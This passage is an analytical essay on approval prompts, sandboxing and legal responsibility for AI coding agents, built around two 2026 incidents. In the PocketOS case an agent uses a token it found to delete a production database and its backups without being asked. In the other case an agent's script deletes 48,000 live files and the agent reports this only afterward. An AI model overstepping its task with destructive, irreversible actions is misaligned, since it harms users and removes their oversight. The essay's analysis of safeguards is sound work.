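Another option is to limit the damage from a mistake. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them. In eight of 11 tasks where a command had hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from the user.

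In the formula, this makes L smaller, so fewer actions need a prompt. It also lets the developer judge what happened, which is easier than predicting the effect of a command. But sending an email, changing or deleting records on somebody else's server, and leaking a password still need a check beforehand, because a file system can't undo them.

### Which actions should wait

These results support letting agents read ordinary files and edit code under version control without asking, since mistakes there are usually easy to undo. Automated review should check most other actions. A person should also approve actions that are hard to reverse and could do serious damage, such as deleting data without a backup, changing a production system, or sending something to people outside the company. Actions that a task never requires should be blocked.

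This is fairly close to what people say they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. The students studied by Pochampally and colleagues also wanted an agent to check in before sending an email. The Microsoft developers typically wanted final approval too, but they could give it by reviewing finished code, without answering a prompt for every command.

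In auto mode, Claude Code's current default, an irreversible action that passes automated review runs without anyone seeing it first. The agent goes back to asking for approval only after automated review has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users can add a standing rule that makes the agent ask before running particular commands, but many will never change the default.

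The prompt also has to be worth reading. For the developer with the untidy database, a useful prompt would show the number of records, a few of the supposed duplicates side by side, and whether a backup exists. She could check that in a minute, and would be more likely to do so if it were her only prompt that afternoon. If the agent had already made a backup and confirmed that the records could be restored from it, the deletion might not need to wait for her.

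## Who answers when a coding or operations agent causes damage

Two incidents from 2026 look a lot like the case of the developer with the untidy database. In April, an agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS. In September, a developer reported that an agent had deleted 48,000 of his files. News reports conflict on both, so it is best to start with what the people involved wrote.

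### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April, the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave this account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

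For this, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains. He says he did not know it could also delete production data, the live data that customers rely on. The agent sent Railway one request, which deleted the production database, and apparently its backups, within nine seconds.

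Crane doesn't mention anyone approving the deletion. Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it requests, didn't require confirmation. Crane also doesn't say whether Cursor's settings let the agent run commands without approval, which matters a good deal for judging his part in the loss.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reproduced his message in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer got everything back.

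Several reports are unreliable on these points. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time he had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports the recovery but also repeats that three months of reservations are gone, and wrongly describes Cursor as Anthropic's product. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* faults PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of a test environment. Crane says the task was in the test environment, but the token let the agent act outside it.

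Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though he admits that Railway's own process made it easy to create one with too much access. Both are partly right, because the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list mostly limit which projects or environments a program can reach, not what it can do there. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, even a narrower token might have let the agent delete the production volume.

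Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and considered Railway's failures arguably worse. He left Anthropic's responsibility for later. Abdelwahab accepted that Railway's API had offered no way to undo a deletion, but stressed that the agent had acted on its own interpretation of the task. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Some outlets simply blamed the agent in their headlines, as 6abc did with *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

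Much of the coverage quoted the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence, because a language model that has to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation that may have little to do with the actual cause. The rule it quoted about destructive commands was also specific to Git, which tracks changes to code, so it didn't clearly cover deleting a volume.

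### The 48,000 files

The only first-hand account of the September incident is a now-deleted Reddit post by a developer whom the agent addressed as Craig. SecurityLab's Russian-language article *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) is one of the fullest reports based on that post, and it notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), Craig was repairing software that analyses historical stock options data. He told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the working files alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of the project.

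The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted Craig's live project, whereas a safe script would have removed only the junctions themselves.

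According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were live. It finished in 103 seconds, and the agent told Craig only afterward. The deletion also destroyed most of what Git needed to restore the files, and Craig had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

These reports don't say which permission mode Craig was using or whether he approved the script. SecurityLab points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, so Craig may not have had that protection.

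Blame fell mainly on Craig. His post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and a bot that summarised them reported that people had harshly criticised him for neglecting basic development practices. TechRadar's first report, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, presented the loss as a warning about AI agents. Its follow-up two days later, *'I broke something'* (2026), also covered the criticism of Craig for having no remote backup, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

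The agent at PocketOS did something that nobody wanted, whereas Craig's agent had a sensible reason to delete the old mirror but did it the wrong way.

### Who could have prevented the losses

| Party | What it controlled at PocketOS | What it controlled in Craig's case |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which token to create and where to keep it | Which folders the agent could change, and whether a second copy existed |
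| Employer | Whether to keep recent backups outside Railway | No employer reported |
| Maker of the coding tool | Cursor: which commands it blocks, and which need approval by default | Anthropic: the same for Claude Code, and which systems its sandbox supports |
| Model developer | Anthropic: how readily the model guesses when it should check or ask | Anthropic: how carefully the model writes a script that deletes files |
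| Hosting provider | Railway: what tokens can do, whether deletions can be undone, and where backups go | None involved |

Several of these parties could each have prevented the PocketOS deletion on their own. The agent couldn't have deleted the database without the token, and a delay at Railway would have left time to undo the request. So each party can truthfully say that someone else could have stopped it.

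Railway's position is weaker because its dashboard, the website where people manage their data by hand, already gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion. The company had therefore recognised the danger and built a remedy, but hadn't applied it to the interface that programs use. It extended the remedy to that interface within days of Crane's post.

Craig's share of the responsibility looks larger. Keeping a second copy on a service such as GitHub costs little, and it would have protected him from a disk failure as well as a faulty script. But Anthropic could have reduced this particular risk for every Windows user.

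### What the law says

An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so courts look for a person or company to hold liable. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) outlines how existing law divides responsibility. Developers can face product liability claims over defects, and organisations that deploy AI can face negligence claims if they failed to take reasonable care. A user's own carelessness can reduce the damages she recovers.

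If an employee negligently approves a harmful command at work, her employer is usually liable to outsiders for the damage. The developer with the untidy database might lose her job over the deleted records, but she is unlikely to have to compensate the customers.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a rental firm sued PocketOS under Californian law, Crane couldn't defend the company by repeating the claim in his post that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". Cursor and Anthropic couldn't use that defence either if PocketOS sued them.

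AB 316 doesn't automatically make anyone liable, though. The rental firm would still have to prove its case, and PocketOS could argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that Railway was partly at fault. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, particularly when a contract already covers the matter.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover either incident.

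The directive wouldn't have helped PocketOS anyway, because only individuals can claim and it doesn't cover the loss of data used professionally. Craig might have a claim in the EU if he was analysing stock options as a hobby and an agent released after that date deleted his files in the same way, but not if it was his job. Most damage by coding agents happens at work, so the directive will leave much of it to national law and contracts.

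Those contracts usually favour the vendor. Standard terms for business software tend to exclude liability for lost data and cap any other liability at about a year's fees. Anthropic's commercial terms followed this pattern in 2025. If a company paid $200 a month for an agent that destroyed a database worth $100,000, a cap of one year's fees would let it recover at most $2,400, even if the exclusion for lost data didn't apply. The company would bear the rest of the loss.

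A rental firm that never signed the vendor's contract isn't bound by the cap, though it may struggle to recover a purely financial loss from a company it never dealt with. The EU directive is stricter because manufacturers can't use a contract to limit what it requires them to pay an injured person.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

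One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators received much of the blame, though people who were not in the control room that day had designed the panel.

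Coding agents can produce similar disputes. Killoran and Park cite a news report that blamed an AI coding agent for outages at Amazon's cloud business, while Amazon attributed them to user error. They worry less about users being wrongly blamed than about people blaming the AI and overlooking the engineers and executives responsible for it. But blaming users also lets those engineers and executives escape scrutiny, and both explanations distract from how the tools work.

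How well the idea fits a person who clicks "approve" depends on what the prompt shows her. Suppose Cursor had shown Crane the agent's request to Railway before sending it. The request included the word "volumeDelete", and he hadn't asked for any deletion, so he would have had good reason to refuse. If he had approved it anyway, it would be fair to hold him partly responsible. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so he couldn't easily have known that it held production data or that the backups might be deleted too. Railway would still be mostly responsible for those facts.

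Suppose Claude Code had asked Craig for permission to run a script that deletes the old mirror, and he had approved it because he wanted the mirror rebuilt. To spot the danger, he would have had to open the script, notice how it handled folders, and remember that 614 of them were junctions. Blaming him for the approval would make him a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure he had little control over.

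The Reddit users who criticised his backups had a stronger case than anyone who would have criticised his approval, because he had full control over his backups and plenty of time to think about them. Elish's operators hadn't designed their control room, whereas developers often choose their own settings, credentials and backups. If an employer makes those choices, the developer who answers the prompts is more like Elish's operators.

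Approval prompts can create moral crumple zones even when nobody intends it. They record that a person said yes, which makes her seem to have been in control. Yet the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about one in seven plainly dangerous commands. If a company knows this and still relies on its developers' approvals, it has arranged for someone to blame but has done little to prevent the damage.

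### Does blame make people check?

There are still good reasons to blame the approver. A person who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to read the approval prompt, and if nobody ever blames her, she may approve everything. She is also often the only person who knows what the task was for.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Besanson and Todeschini cite work by Skitka and colleagues (2000) on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. People who were explicitly accountable for accuracy checked more and made fewer errors of both omission (missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it) and commission (following the aid's bad advice).

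The survey by Besanson and Todeschini is less encouraging. People generally wanted more accuracy from AI at work than in their personal lives, but this was less common among those who relied on it more at work, who will also answer the most prompts. The survey can't show which came first, since people who don't mind errors may be more willing to rely on AI. Wu and colleagues found that developers on safety-critical systems weren't more careful than others, although they presumably bore more responsibility.

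Accountability can help only if the approver has the information she needs. Even if Craig had been afraid of being blamed, he might have read the script three times without thinking of junctions. Developers also need to know their responsibilities in advance. Telling them that they answer for every deletion they approve may change what they do, but blaming one of them for a duty nobody had mentioned can't improve the decision she has already made.

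A developer who fears blame may be too careful, refusing harmless actions or spending ten minutes on a prompt that needs one. She may also hide mistakes. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, because they want to learn about errors before those errors cause accidents.

The strongest objection to blaming only the approver is that it gives everyone else less reason to improve. If Crane had accepted the blame, he might have become much more careful, but that would have protected only one company. Because he publicly blamed Railway, its customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion by an agent. That doesn't excuse him for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it, but it suggests that blame does more good when it also falls on people who can fix the problem for many users.

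### Three ways to assign responsibility

One rule is to hold people responsible for what they controlled. Crane would answer for the token, Cursor for which commands its tool runs without approval, and Railway for accepting an irreversible request. This seems fair because it never blames anybody for another person's choice. It works less well when the agent made the crucial choice. People can agree that the agent decided to delete the database and conclude that nobody is responsible, unless the rule also holds responsible whoever gave the agent so much freedom.

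To apply this rule, investigators need to know who changed which settings, what each credential allowed, what the agent ran, and exactly what any prompt displayed. They also need to distinguish the agent's actions from a person's. Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from any other program with the same token. If each agent had its own token, the host's logs would show which agent made each request.

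Another rule assigns responsibility to whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a related test for negligence, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the loss multiplied by its probability. The formula for permission prompts uses the same comparison but also includes the chance that a person catches the harm.

Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, and each year one in 10,000 loses $50,000 when an agent deletes a database (all numbers here are invented). The expected damage is ten losses, or $500,000 a year. A 48-hour delay that costs the host $100,000 a year and prevents nearly all of this damage is clearly worth having. Separate backups for every customer, at $240 each, would cost $24 million a year. Each customer's expected loss is only $5 a year, so this risk alone wouldn't justify buying them. Many customers should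 have separate backups anyway because of other risks, but the host is in a much better position to prevent this one.

This rule suits accidents that several parties could have prevented, and it encourages the most useful precautions. But it needs more evidence than the control rule, including earlier incidents, customer complaints, and the price of each precaution. Crane says Railway's customers had been asking for narrower tokens for years. If so, those requests would help show what Railway could have foreseen. Vendors hold much of this evidence, so the rule won't work well unless courts or regulators can make them disclose it.

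Responsibility could also be divided by benefit, so that whoever gains from the agent pays for the damage. Vendors might bear little of the loss under this rule. If an agent saves a developer $2,000 of time a month and costs $200, she gains $1,800 and the vendor gains at most $200. Dividing a loss in those proportions would leave her with at least 90% of it. The vendor already knows its revenue, but the user would have difficulty proving how much time she had saved.

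Benefit makes more sense as an argument for insurance. In the example with 100,000 customers, charging each an extra $5 a year would cover all the losses. Full compensation might make people careless with tokens and backups, so customers should probably still bear part of any loss.

The car rental firms didn't choose the agent, couldn't have stopped it, and gained from it only indirectly. All three rules suggest that PocketOS should answer to the firms first and then try to recover part of the cost from Railway or Cursor, though it might recover very little under standard contract terms.

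The responsibility of a person who clicks "approve" depends more on how much control she had and whether she could have prevented the damage than on whether she benefited. She should answer for dangers that the approval prompt made clear and that she had time to consider. Her employer should answer for the access it gave the agent, and the tool's maker should answer for dangers that the prompt concealed.

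The public accounts of both incidents are too incomplete to apply that standard, because they don't show what permissions the agents had or whether anyone saw a prompt. Companies that use agents should record both automatically, where the agent can't access the records. The log of Craig's cleanup script survived, but the script destroyed most of his project's history.
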